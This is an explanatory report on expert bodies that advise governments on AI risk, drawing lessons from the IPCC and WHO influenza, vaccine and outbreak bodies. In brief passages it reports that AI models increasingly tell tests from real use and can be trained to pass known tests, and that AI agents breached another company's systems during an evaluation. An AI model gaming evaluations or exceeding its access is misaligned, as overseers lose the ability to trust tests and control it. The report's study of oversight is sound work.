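# Standing expert bodies that give governments consensus scientific advice on AI risk

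## What is a standing expert body, and why would governments want one for AI?

A standing expert body is a group of specialists who tell governments what the research on a subject shows. It has a lasting mandate, membership and staff. Governments create such bodies when they have to make decisions on subjects where few officials can judge the evidence themselves. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), two UN organisations founded it in 1988, and thousands of experts summarise climate research through it every five to seven years. The UN General Assembly created such a body for artificial intelligence (AI) in August 2025, and a separate international group has written assessments of the most advanced AI systems since 2024.

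These experts produce a scientific assessment, which is a structured judgement of what existing research shows, how certain the findings are, and where they conflict. They do not run experiments for it. The IPCC, for example, takes no climate measurements of its own, as Brazil's national climate panel (PBMC) explains in *Policy directed by science*. IPCC authors review the thousands of relevant papers published each year and set out what scientists know, what they do not know, and where they disagree. Consensus here means a statement that the members are willing to issue jointly, even though no member has to endorse every point in it.

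A standing expert body differs from several similar institutions. Unlike a regulator, it cannot issue binding rules or punish those who break them. Research institutes produce new evidence. They include the AI safety institutes that some governments now run, whose staff test AI models themselves. A one-off commission may do exactly what a standing body does, but it disbands after delivering its report, so whoever wants the next report has to recruit members again. An emergency committee meets in response to an event, such as a disease outbreak, and advises on that event. Most of the argument for a standing body is that it also works in years without an emergency.

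### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

The usual rule for standing expert bodies is that the information they provide should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The rule comes from climate science, where the IPCC (2010) described its goal this way in a statement on its principles. The UN's new body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) (the UN Panel), describes itself in the same words.

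Two examples show the difference between a finding and a recommendation. The second *International AI Safety Report* found that it has become more common for AI models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This finding matters to any government that relies on such tests, but it leaves open what the government should do. When the UN Panel launched its first report in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That recommendation came from a political officeholder, as the rule intends.

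The work is divided this way because whether to wait depends on how much risk a society will bear and what it would give up to reduce it. A computer scientist's opinion on those questions counts for no more than anyone else's. There is also a tactical reason. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that experts who don't prescribe policy keep their scientific credibility and avoid getting entangled in global politics. PBMC reports that some IPCC authors like to compare themselves to mapmakers.

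Even an expert body that avoids recommending policies must decide what to leave out of its reports. The scholarly chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality* points out that the IPCC is both scientific and governmental, and so presumably runs into contradictions between the two. Under the IPCC's governing principles, reports should be neutral on policy, but authors may have to deal with factors bearing on particular policies. The UN Panel is in the same position. Its members write that including more languages in AI "requires targeted investment", and that building national and regional safety institutes may help governments gain capacity. These statements are close to advice, but they just about stay within the neutrality rule because they implicitly say only that a measure would help if a government wants the result, and leave the government to decide whether it does.

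### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Experts can keep to the rule and still produce something nobody uses. Cash, Clark and colleagues took up that problem in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), an article on how science comes to influence environmental and development policy. Their answer was that such efforts are more likely to work when they make information more credible, more relevant and more legitimate at the same time. (Their word for relevance is "salience".) A working paper from the year before, by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, spells out the terms:

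- Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Relevance is whether it bears on the choices the audience actually faces. Information that comes too early or too late, or at the wrong scale, fails here.
- Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for the interests and circumstances of the people concerned.

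The tests come from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The main danger there is that the scientist answers a question the official does not have. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must decide whom to believe. If the scientist instead advises two officials with different interests, each will want to know whose concerns shaped the work.

All three tests depend on people's judgement, so a geological survey can be credible to a state government but not to the farmers whose wells it describes. People who cannot check the science judge it by who took part and which organisations backed it. Doing well on two tests does not make up for failing the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was written for the parties to the biodiversity convention. They largely ignored it because the assessors had asked questions that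 did not interest them. The early IPCC took great care over peer review and the vetting of participants, but developing countries still began to object that few of their scientists were involved.

Improving one of the three can damage another. Suppose a panel on AI invites ministries to help choose its questions and comment on its drafts. The questions will improve, because the ministries know what they have to decide, but outsiders may suspect that the ministries shaped the answers as well. If the panel excludes the ministries, it avoids that suspicion but loses their help with the questions. Pouget and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in choosing sources. Requiring peer-reviewed research protects rigour but excludes the most current information about AI, much of which companies hold privately. The tests do not always conflict. Bringing developing-country scientists into an assessment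 that northern scientists dominate can improve all three, since they supply missing knowledge, ask different questions and give their governments a stake in the result.

This scheme rests on a literature review, workshops and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, in which the researchers themselves judged what had succeeded. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for the balance. Still, the scheme has proved useful as a checklist in other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* used it to study health advice, with "quality" in place of credibility.

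### The evidence dilemma

For AI, the relevance of advice depends largely on timing. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed. The UN Panel gives more weight to the second risk, since it may be too late to make the decision by the time the evidence exists.

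Every new technology poses some version of this problem, but AI is a hard case because it advances so quickly. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Taken at face value, that means the length grows three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next. Much of the evidence is also controlled by developers, the companies and laboratories that train the models. They design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

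An expert body can shorten the time between evidence appearing and governments receiving an assessment of it that they trust. It can also report how limited the evidence is, so that a government that acts early knows what risk it is taking. It cannot resolve the dilemma, however, because it cannot make harms appear any sooner. A government that would rather do nothing could also use a lack of consensus as an excuse, in which case the body's reports would have prolonged the delay. Much therefore depends on whether the experts report what is uncertain as carefully as what is settled.

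### Why a permanent body

A good commission could supply most of this once. The case for permanence is about what happens afterwards.

One reason governments might want a standing expert body is to support international negotiation. Pouget and colleagues argue that a shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it never guaranteed cooperation. This reading of history is hard to test, and they add that AI's impacts are harder to measure than climate change and more entangled with national strategic interests. Still, delegates who disagree about what AI systems can do seem likely to struggle to agree on what to do about them. The UN intended the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* as a common scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026.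 Delegates will need updated evidence by the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

A shared body also lets states draw on specialists they could not hire themselves. According to the UN Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Panel also cites UN trade and development figures showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A shared body does not give these states the means to inspect a model themselves, and the Panel says they will continue to depend on systems they can neither build nor audit.

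The remaining reason is that working relations take years to build, and the best evidence for this comes from the American Great Plains. Much of the region depends on one aquifer, and farmers have been pumping too much water out of it. Cash and colleagues found that in southwest Nebraska, the manager of the local water district and a county agricultural adviser had been bringing together farmers, state officials, university researchers and federal geologists since the 1970s. The farmers and officials asked what would happen to the water if the district capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. The scientists built models that could answer these questions, and peer review and local well data kept the models credible to both groups.

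Several water districts in Texas had no such ties. By the late 1990s their managers saw that they had to limit pumping and were ready to do it, but they had no information that would convince their constituents and no good way to tell which limits would work. They first had to get to know the state agencies and universities. An aquifer drains slowly enough that a late start can still work. A government facing a dangerous AI model may have weeks, and that would be a bad time to start working out which experts to call, whether they have conflicts of interest, and who may show them confidential data. Groundwater is only an analogy for AI, and the speed of AI can also count against a standing body, since one with settled habits can be slow.

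### From an "IPCC for AI" to Bletchley

People had discussed an IPCC for AI for several years before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the matter urgent. Mulgan and Siddarth's Global AI Observatory was one of the proposals made in 2023. They complained that no institution existed to advise the world on AI's risks and opportunities. The observatory would keep a database of incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it) and a register of the most consequential systems. It would also collect basic data on spending and use, run working groups on fields such as jobs and education, and publish an annual report. It would offer governments options for regulation, including model laws, which is in tension with Mulgan and Siddarth's wish to put facts and analysis ahead of prescription. They thought it would have to work far faster than the IPCC.

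In October 2023 two technology executives, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, proposed a narrower body in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They argued that the world had to address lawmakers' basic lack of understanding of AI before rushing to over-regulate it. Computer scientists and researchers would lead and staff the panel, with no political appointees or diplomats. It would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, which they believed would help it avoid conflicts of interest. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The panel should confine itself to safety and security, avoid acquiring regulatory authority, and have stable funding. It should also protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing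 detailed information.

Suleyman and another signatory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were running AI companies at the time, and Schmidt had run Google. A developer could easily support a panel that has no powers and promises to guard trade secrets, though that does not make the argument wrong. Mulgan and Siddarth suspected that the large corporations wanted to control the agenda, and they proposed that their observatory set rules for access to models and perhaps reward whistleblowers.

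Governments chose something smaller than either. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It did not create a standing body. The initial mandate ran for one year, and Britain alone set the procedures. In August 2024, a year before the General Assembly created the UN Panel, Pouget and colleagues were still asking for a permanent home, long-term resources and an enduring mandate.

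## What do standing expert bodies in public health do between and during emergencies?

Public health has had permanent expert bodies for more than seventy years, and influenza is the best case to study because expert work on it is continuous. The expert committee on influenza of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, first met in 1952, according to WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022). A network of laboratories, the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), grew up around that committee. Twice a year, the network's leading scientists recommend which viruses the next influenza vaccine should protect against.

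### From a swab to a vaccine

Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, and antibodies from an old vaccine gradually stop binding to them. WHO therefore convenes experts to review the vaccine every year. Because a new vaccine takes about six months to make, they meet in February to choose strains for the northern winter and in September for the southern one.

The work starts in national laboratories called National Influenza Centres. In September 2022 WHO counted 148 of them in 124 countries. They test swabs from patients and report the results to a public database. From 2014 to 2019 the network tested an average of 3.4 million specimens a year. About 20,000 virus samples a year go on to the next stage, or roughly one for every 170 specimens.

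The national centres choose which viruses to send. *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, tells them to choose viruses from the last four to eight weeks. It gives priority to viruses whose subtype the centres cannot determine and to those from clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks. WHO helps poorer countries with the cost of shipping, but in 2019 only eight of the world's 17 influenza transmission zones sent enough specimens before the vaccine meeting for scientists to identify new variants reliably.

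The samples go to larger laboratories that WHO calls Collaborating Centres. WHO currently lists seven, in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States, which has two. It also lists four Essential Regulatory Laboratories, which help to standardise the vaccines. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) adds that centres in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong have just joined or soon will.

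Scientists at these centres sequence the viruses' genes and test whether the existing vaccine would still work. They infect ferrets with a vaccine virus and collect the antibodies the animals produce. Then they dilute the antibodies step by step until they no longer block a newly collected virus. A titre of 640 means the antibodies still blocked the virus when diluted 640-fold.

By February 2026, a new branch of the H3N2 virus, subclade K, had become dominant in many countries. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) includes tests on six recent subclade K viruses. Against these viruses, antibodies to the H3N2 virus in the previous northern egg-based vaccine reached a titre of 40 at most, while antibodies to a subclade K virus from Darwin reached titres between 320 and 1,280. Tests on blood from vaccinated children and adults showed the same pattern.

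About 50 scientists met for a week in Istanbul to review these results. According to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026), they also considered how well the last vaccine had performed and which strains would be easiest to mass-produce. Other groups supplied forecasts of which viruses would spread and confidential estimates of vaccine effectiveness.

Only nine of the participants were formal advisers, each representing a Collaborating Centre or a regulatory laboratory. Four of the nine declared that their research units had received money from vaccine companies or the pharmaceutical industry's federation. WHO told everyone this at the start, judged it was not a conflict of interest, and let all four stay. The few laboratories that know how to prepare a vaccine virus also work with the companies that need one, so it would be hard to find equally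 expert people without such ties.

On 27 February the experts recommended replacing all three viruses in the vaccine. They recommended different versions of the viruses for vaccines grown in eggs and for other kinds, partly because some viruses change when grown in eggs. The recommendation is not binding. National or regional authorities approve the vaccines each country uses, though in practice regulators and manufacturers work from WHO's list.

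The influenza experts name the viruses they think manufacturers should use, which is more prescriptive than anything the IPCC does. Hardly anyone accuses them of making policy, probably because the question is narrow and everyone wants a vaccine that matches the virus. Governments still decide questions on which people's values differ, such as who gets the vaccine free.

### A decision with a fixed date

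Manufacturers start preparing seasonal influenza vaccines before experts announce which viruses to include. In *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations*, Rockman and Laurie (2025), of the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus, describe how laboratories cross circulating viruses with a high-yielding one so that manufacturers can grow enough of them. The laboratories do this "at risk", before the experts choose the viruses, and some of the work is wasted. Even so, the vaccine becomes available only 22 to 26 weeks after the recommendation. The first doses for the northern hemisphere arrive in August in the United States and in September in Britain.

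Waiting longer would give the experts better evidence but leave less time to make the vaccine. In February 2019 they put off the H3N2 choice by four weeks, and production of that component ran five to seven weeks late. Rockman and Laurie estimate that a four-week delay could cut the northern production window from 25 weeks to between 15 and 17, since the candidate viruses and testing materials would also be late. They cite a modelling study in which a later choice would have improved the match in only one of nine northern seasons. A vaccine maker has an interest in long lead times, but the 2019 delay supports Rockman and Laurie's point.

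The fixed date also has a drawback. In the 2025–26 season, subclade K emerged too late for the northern vaccine, which then matched the circulating viruses poorly. It was also too recent for the 2026 southern vaccine, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. The southern update still helped somewhat, because its antibodies recognised many subclade K viruses well in laboratory tests. CIDRAP also reported that the shots gave more protection than expected. The February 2026 meeting then added subclade K, and in September the experts recommended the same viruses for the 2027 southern season, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*.

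GISRS handles its own version of the evidence dilemma by setting the date of each decision in advance. The experts use whatever evidence they have by then, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. This works partly because the experts revisit almost the same question every six months, and partly because a poorly matched vaccine is still better than none. A wrong decision about whether to release a dangerous AI model might be harder to correct.

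### What the routine is worth in an emergency

The same meetings are also used to prepare for a pandemic. The September 2026 agenda included recent animal influenza viruses and whether laboratories should develop new candidate vaccine viruses against them (WHO, 2026). Most of this work will never protect anyone, because most animal viruses that infect a person do not spread further among people. But *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) argues that reacting only to outbreaks means starting late, and that health agencies should also monitor animals and the environment to detect threats before human cases pile up.

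When COVID-19 arrived, countries turned to their influenza laboratories, which had a head start because their staff already knew how to take swabs, ship them and report the results. Nepal's National Influenza Centre became the country's first COVID-19 reference laboratory in January 2020. Afghanistan collected its first COVID-19 sample at a clinic that was already taking influenza swabs, and shipped it to the national centre for confirmation. In 2020 and 2021 the world's National Influenza Centres carried out 44.2 million tests for COVID-19 and 6.7 million for influenza. These figures come from WHO's own anniversary account, which WHO had an incentive to make flattering, and they don't show how countries would have managed without the centres.

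The network's reliability depends on the governments that fund it. The United States was WHO's largest funder, and NPR reports that the flow of samples slowed when its funding stopped. Other rich countries began paying for their own shipments, and WHO says the number of viruses shared later rose. After the US withdrawal took effect in January 2026, American government scientists joined the February meeting by video. Dan Jernigan, a former senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, feared that the other experts would have less reason to pick a virus circulating in the United States. They picked subclade K, which was spreading there too, and a virus from Pennsylvania. Jernigan still doubts that the system is secure in the long run.

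### Standing guidance on vaccines

Most questions about vaccines can come up at any time of year. A health ministry may want to know at what age to vaccinate against measles, or whether one dose of a vaccine would be enough instead of two. WHO's Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, a permanent group set up in 1999, advises on such questions. It has up to 15 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their employers or countries.

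WHO's vaccine advisory group, SAGE, normally meets twice a year but does much of its work between meetings. For a difficult question, WHO sets up a working group that spends months collecting studies and judging how far to trust them. The working group drafts recommendations, which the full group debates, revises and sends to WHO's Director-General. WHO then publishes a position paper, which stands until new evidence justifies a revision. National committees decide what suits their own country, given its budget and diseases. Their independence depends on their governments, and in 2025 the US health secretary replaced every member of the American committee.

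In an emergency, a group like this can answer some questions before the evidence is available. In October 2020, before there were results from the first large trials of COVID-19 vaccines, the immunization advisers published a plan for who should be vaccinated first if doses were scarce. The order depended on how widely the virus was spreading and how many doses a country had. When the trial results came, the advisers could fit them into a plan that governments had already seen. A panel on AI could similarly work out what governments might do about a capability before any model has it.

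### Experts on call

Advice is of limited use to a country that has nobody to carry it out. In 2000 WHO and its partners set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), through which countries can borrow specialists during an outbreak. Its more than 250 members are institutions such as public health agencies, universities, laboratories and aid organisations.

A deployment usually begins when a country asks for help. A small team at WHO lists the specialists the country needs, for example two epidemiologists and a laboratory specialist who speak French, and sends the request to the member institutions. The institutions offer staff, and WHO and the country choose among them together. The institution generally keeps paying the person's salary, while WHO covers travel and living costs. This is cheap because WHO does not have to employ hundreds of specialists to wait for an outbreak.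 But the institutions can say no, and they are most likely to do so in a pandemic, when every country needs its own people at home.

COVID-19 exposed this weakness, and the Global Health Emergency Corps is one response to it. WHO launched the corps in 2023. The name suggests a team in uniform, but WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* (2025) says that it is not a separate organisation. WHO uses the term for the people in each country who already work on health emergencies, together with the networks that connect them. The framework asks governments to organise these people at three levels:

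- an emergency workforce in each country that can grow quickly in a crisis;
- surge teams that can deploy at home or abroad and work with teams from elsewhere;
- leaders who already know their counterparts in other countries.

The connected leaders are the newest part of the idea. According to WHO, most countries had to improvise new leadership structures in 2020, often under senior officials with little experience of health emergencies. WHO's framework includes an imagined history in which the corps already exists in January 2020, its members recognise the threat within days, and countries contain the virus together. Nobody can test this story, and it skips the hardest step, which is getting governments to act. The framework leaves every decision with national authorities. In 2020, governments with access to much the same information made very different choices, so good contacts among health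 officials would have helped only where ministers listened to them.

Countries can at least practise using the corps. In April 2025 WHO ran Exercise Polaris, a two-day simulation in which more than 15 countries responded to an outbreak of a fictional virus. Such an exercise can reveal that a phone number is out of date or that two agencies each think the other is in charge. It reveals less about how politicians will behave in a real outbreak, when closing a border costs money.

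### Declaring an emergency

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, give WHO a way to tell the world that an outbreak has become an international problem. They define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. They also oblige governments to notify WHO of certain outbreaks.

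When an outbreak may be a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's Director-General convenes an emergency committee. The Director-General picks members from WHO's roster of experts whose knowledge fits the event, including at least one nominated by the affected country. After the affected country presents its view, the committee advises on whether the event is an emergency and what countries should do about it. The Director-General makes the decision, and any temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

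The committee's rules, roster and legal definition are permanent, but its members come together only for a specific event. Having the rules in place saves the weeks it would take to agree on a procedure during an outbreak. The experts can still disagree, but a divided committee cannot block a declaration, because the Director-General makes the decision. On 22 and 23 January 2020 the committee split over whether COVID-19 was an emergency. It met again on 30 January and advised that it was, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. In July 2022 the committee could not reach consensus on mpox, and the Director-General declared an emergency anyway.

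For a long time, WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". A declaration at either level attracts attention and may release money, but it doesn't give WHO the power to make a country act.

### NERVTAG and SAGE in Britain

When COVID-19 began, Britain had both a standing advisory group and one that the government activates in a crisis. The standing group, the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG), had advised the health department since 2014. The crisis group was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which is unrelated to the WHO immunization advisory group with the same initials. When an emergency begins, the government's chief scientific adviser convenes SAGE, invites experts to suit the event, and passes their advice to ministers.

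NERVTAG discussed the new virus on 13 January 2020, and SAGE first met about it nine days later, on 22 January. Contreras and colleagues explain why a gap of that length can matter a great deal in an epidemic. If each infected person infects R others, a measure introduced k generations of infection late has to deal with roughly R^k times as many infections. With an R of 3, a delay of two generations, which was about ten days for COVID-19, means nine times as many infections.

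The groups complemented each other. NERVTAG already had members, a chair and a relationship with the health department, so it could start at once, but its expertise was mainly in respiratory viruses, which was too narrow for the government to rely on alone. SAGE started later but could bring in modellers, behavioural scientists and others, and it drew on NERVTAG for advice about the virus itself.

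The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that scientific advisers in the years before the pandemic had too little freedom to dissent and faced too little outside challenge, and that groupthink often weakened their advice. It also found that Britain had prepared mainly for influenza. These criticisms concerned the whole system of preparedness advice, of which NERVTAG was one part, but they point to a risk in any standing body. Working together for years helps members learn whom to call, but it can also lead them to share assumptions that nobody questions.

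The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. It found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government never made its aims clear enough to SAGE. Advisers can't easily say which measures are best without knowing whether the aim is to stop the virus or to slow it. The Inquiry wanted the government to keep a register of experts for future emergencies, recruit them openly, and include representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Those changes would make SAGE more like a standing body between crises.

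The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down England one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. *Insights from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry on Pandemic Lessons* (Posta, 2026) repeats this figure in an account of two discussions among risk and crisis professionals. The figure comes from a model, so it is less certain than a count of deaths. It also reflects the combined delay of advisers and ministers, and doesn't show how much of that delay better advice would have prevented.

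The crisis managers in Posta's study blamed the make-up of SAGE, complaining that none of its 56 members was a professional crisis manager. Their criticism is reasonable, even if crisis managers could be expected to make it. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people will need a hospital bed next month, but organising the response takes a different skill. The participants thought the government had mistaken scientific advice for strategic leadership.

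Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Britain in 2016 and revealed out-of-date protective equipment and too few intensive care beds. The government kept the report from the public and, in Posta's account, does not seem to have acted on it urgently enough. Britain still had several of these problems when COVID-19 arrived four years later.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

People who want a standing body for AI often point to public health. Such a body could copy many of the arrangements described above, but three differences between viruses and AI systems would change how those arrangements work.

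A laboratory can study influenza using a sample from a sick person, without an owner's permission, but AI systems have owners who can limit access. For most frontier models, a government laboratory can test what the public can use, but the developer decides whether it may see the training data, unreleased versions or internal test results. Models whose weights anyone can download are closer to the health case, since any laboratory can get a copy. Governments also sometimes treat viruses as property. Countries have argued over who may use the samples they share, and investigators of the origin of COVID-19 depended on China for access. Unlike most governments that withhold samples, however, a developer makes money from the system being assessed. Ownership also has an advantage, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts, which nobody can do with influenza.

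AI systems also change by design, whereas influenza viruses mutate without a plan, and scientists have decades of data on how they do it. The northern winter comes at the same time every year, so influenza experts can schedule their meetings in advance. AI developers change their models on their own schedule, and may do so the week after an assessment appears. Unlike a virus, a model can be trained to do well on a known test, and models are also getting better at telling a test from real use. Two meetings a year would suit AI only if the experts could also meet when an important model comes out.

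The most awkward difference is that AI has no agreed case definition, which in medicine is the set of criteria for deciding who counts as having a disease. Laboratories in Lomé and Oslo can test for influenza using the same criteria for a positive result, so their counts can be combined and a sudden rise is meaningful. With AI, it is unclear even what to count. Suppose that a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice and the user ignores it, or that a criminal uses a model to write an email that he could have written himself. One database might list both as incidents and another neither. Until experts agree on such cases, nobody can say whether incidents are becoming more common, and people will argue over any trigger based on their number or severity each time someone wants to use it.

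This last problem is probably the easiest of the three to work on. Doctors also had to write their definitions, and they revise them as they learn more about a disease. A standing body for AI could begin with a narrow class of events that most people would recognise, such as the theft of a frontier model, and widen it later. The table shows what each function of the health bodies might look like for AI.

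| Function | In public health | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | National laboratories test specimens all year and send a selection to seven larger centres. | AI safety institutes run the same tests on new models and pool the results. For anything that is not public, they need the developer's cooperation or a law. |
| Routine advice | Influenza experts answer one narrow question on fixed dates. Immunization advisers keep their guidance in force until the evidence changes. | A panel reports on fixed dates which dangerous capabilities current models have, and updates its answer after a major release. |
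| Rosters | GOARN's member institutions lend specialists when a country asks for help. | Institutions agree in advance to release specialists, who have already declared their interests and signed confidentiality terms. Many of the best candidates work for developers. |
| Exercises | Polaris tested how countries work together. Cygnus found weaknesses that Britain did not fix in time. | Governments and developers rehearse an event such as the theft of a model, publish the weaknesses they find, and check a year later whether anyone has fixed them. |
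| Triggers | A committee advises whether an outbreak meets a legal definition, and WHO's Director-General decides. | Governments agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and name one official who can declare it, even if the experts are divided. |

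## Which expert bodies now advise governments on AI risk?

Four international groups advise governments on AI risk, whereas influenza has a single system under WHO. The oldest produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UN Panel covers the most subjects. The European Union (EU) has a scientific panel that advises the regulator under its AI Act, and a network connects the government institutes that test AI models. In practice, the four groups differ most in what they can do when they find something worrying.

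### The International AI Safety Report

The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave its chair, Yoshua Bengio, an unusual amount of power. He picked the writers and senior advisers, set the scope and had the final decision on the content, down to the wording. The governments that attended the Bletchley summit nominated members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on the drafts. If the nominees could not agree, Bengio decided, and those who still objected could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, so no government could veto the text. These rules covered only the first report, but Bengio had the same ultimate responsibility for the second.

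In July 2025, the nominees listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice included Canada's chief science adviser, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Sony's chief technology officer (for Japan) and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Many of the others were officials of the government that nominated them. The United States was not among the 29 nations that, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each nominated one person for the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026).

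More than 30 people wrote that second report, most of them from universities and research organisations. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the nominees, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers decided which comments to use. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the first report. Since both commented on drafts, this can only mean that neither could insist on a change.

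The *International AI Safety Report* is timed to the AI summits that began at Bletchley. An interim report came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 for Paris, and the second in February 2026 for New Delhi. In October 2025 the team published the first of two shorter "key updates", because a year between reports was too long when AI can change significantly within months or even weeks (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025).

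The first update covered capabilities, and its main finding was that recent gains had come largely from training models to reason step by step, and less from making them bigger. It also reported that several leading developers had added safeguards to their newest models as a precaution against misuse of the models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The second update, which the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both updates gave governments newer evidence before the next full report.

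For the second full report, Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Dropping these left more room for topics like cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and avoided duplicating the UN Panel's work. Bengio and colleagues also added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. This was sensible, because a minister planning a law needs to know what models might do when it takes effect, and a review of published studies mostly describes older models.

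It is debatable whether the group that produces the International AI Safety Report is a standing body. It has a chair, a staff and a record of regular publication, but its mandate comes from a summit agreement and no permanent institution supports it. Britain agreed in 2025 to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term international home for it. In February 2026 the secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the report's Office of the Chair. Staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, shared the secretariat's work.

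The summits are a weak foundation too. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) criticises the series for still relying on informal governance, agendas set by each host, and an ad hoc secretariat. Its co-authors include Bengio and two members of the report's own secretariat, so these three know the problem at first hand and have an interest in a more permanent arrangement. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). If the team keeps to its habit, a third report would come out shortly before then.

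### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has the firmer legal basis. Governments promised to create it when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the General Assembly did so on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution directs the Panel to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Safety Report mentions the benefits of AI but concentrates on its risks, whereas the Panel is meant to weigh the two together.

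The Secretary-General proposed the UN Panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight members are from Africa. By comparison, three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the second Safety Report are African. The UN Panel includes computer scientists and people who study ethics, children's rights and health. Its members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

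The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They write the reports themselves, with help from three drafting staff at the United Nations University, who answer to the Panel on substance and to the university only on administrative matters. Rapporteurs from several UN agencies also assist, and a UN office coordinates the secretariat, with money from three governments and a private foundation.

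The UN Panel's 40 members also approve the final text, and no government has to agree to it. They describe their first report as a broad consensus. Neither co-chair can settle a dispute alone, as Bengio can for the Safety Report. Bengio is also a member of the Panel, where he has to persuade the others.

The resolution provides for an annual report and thematic briefs (short papers on urgent issues). The Panel presents the annual report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. So far it has published only a preliminary version, in July 2026. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026) and should be ready for the second Dialogue that May.

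In July the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed possible subjects for briefs, such as AI and the environment, child safety, and whether AI rules are effective. In September the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a first brief on a different subject, AI agents that had breached another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them.

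The resolution confines the Panel to the non-military domain, so it does not assess autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. This boundary is awkward because a laboratory, a criminal gang and an army can all use the same model. For example, the Panel can consider whether AI might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but it treats the same question about a country's armed forces as outside its mandate.

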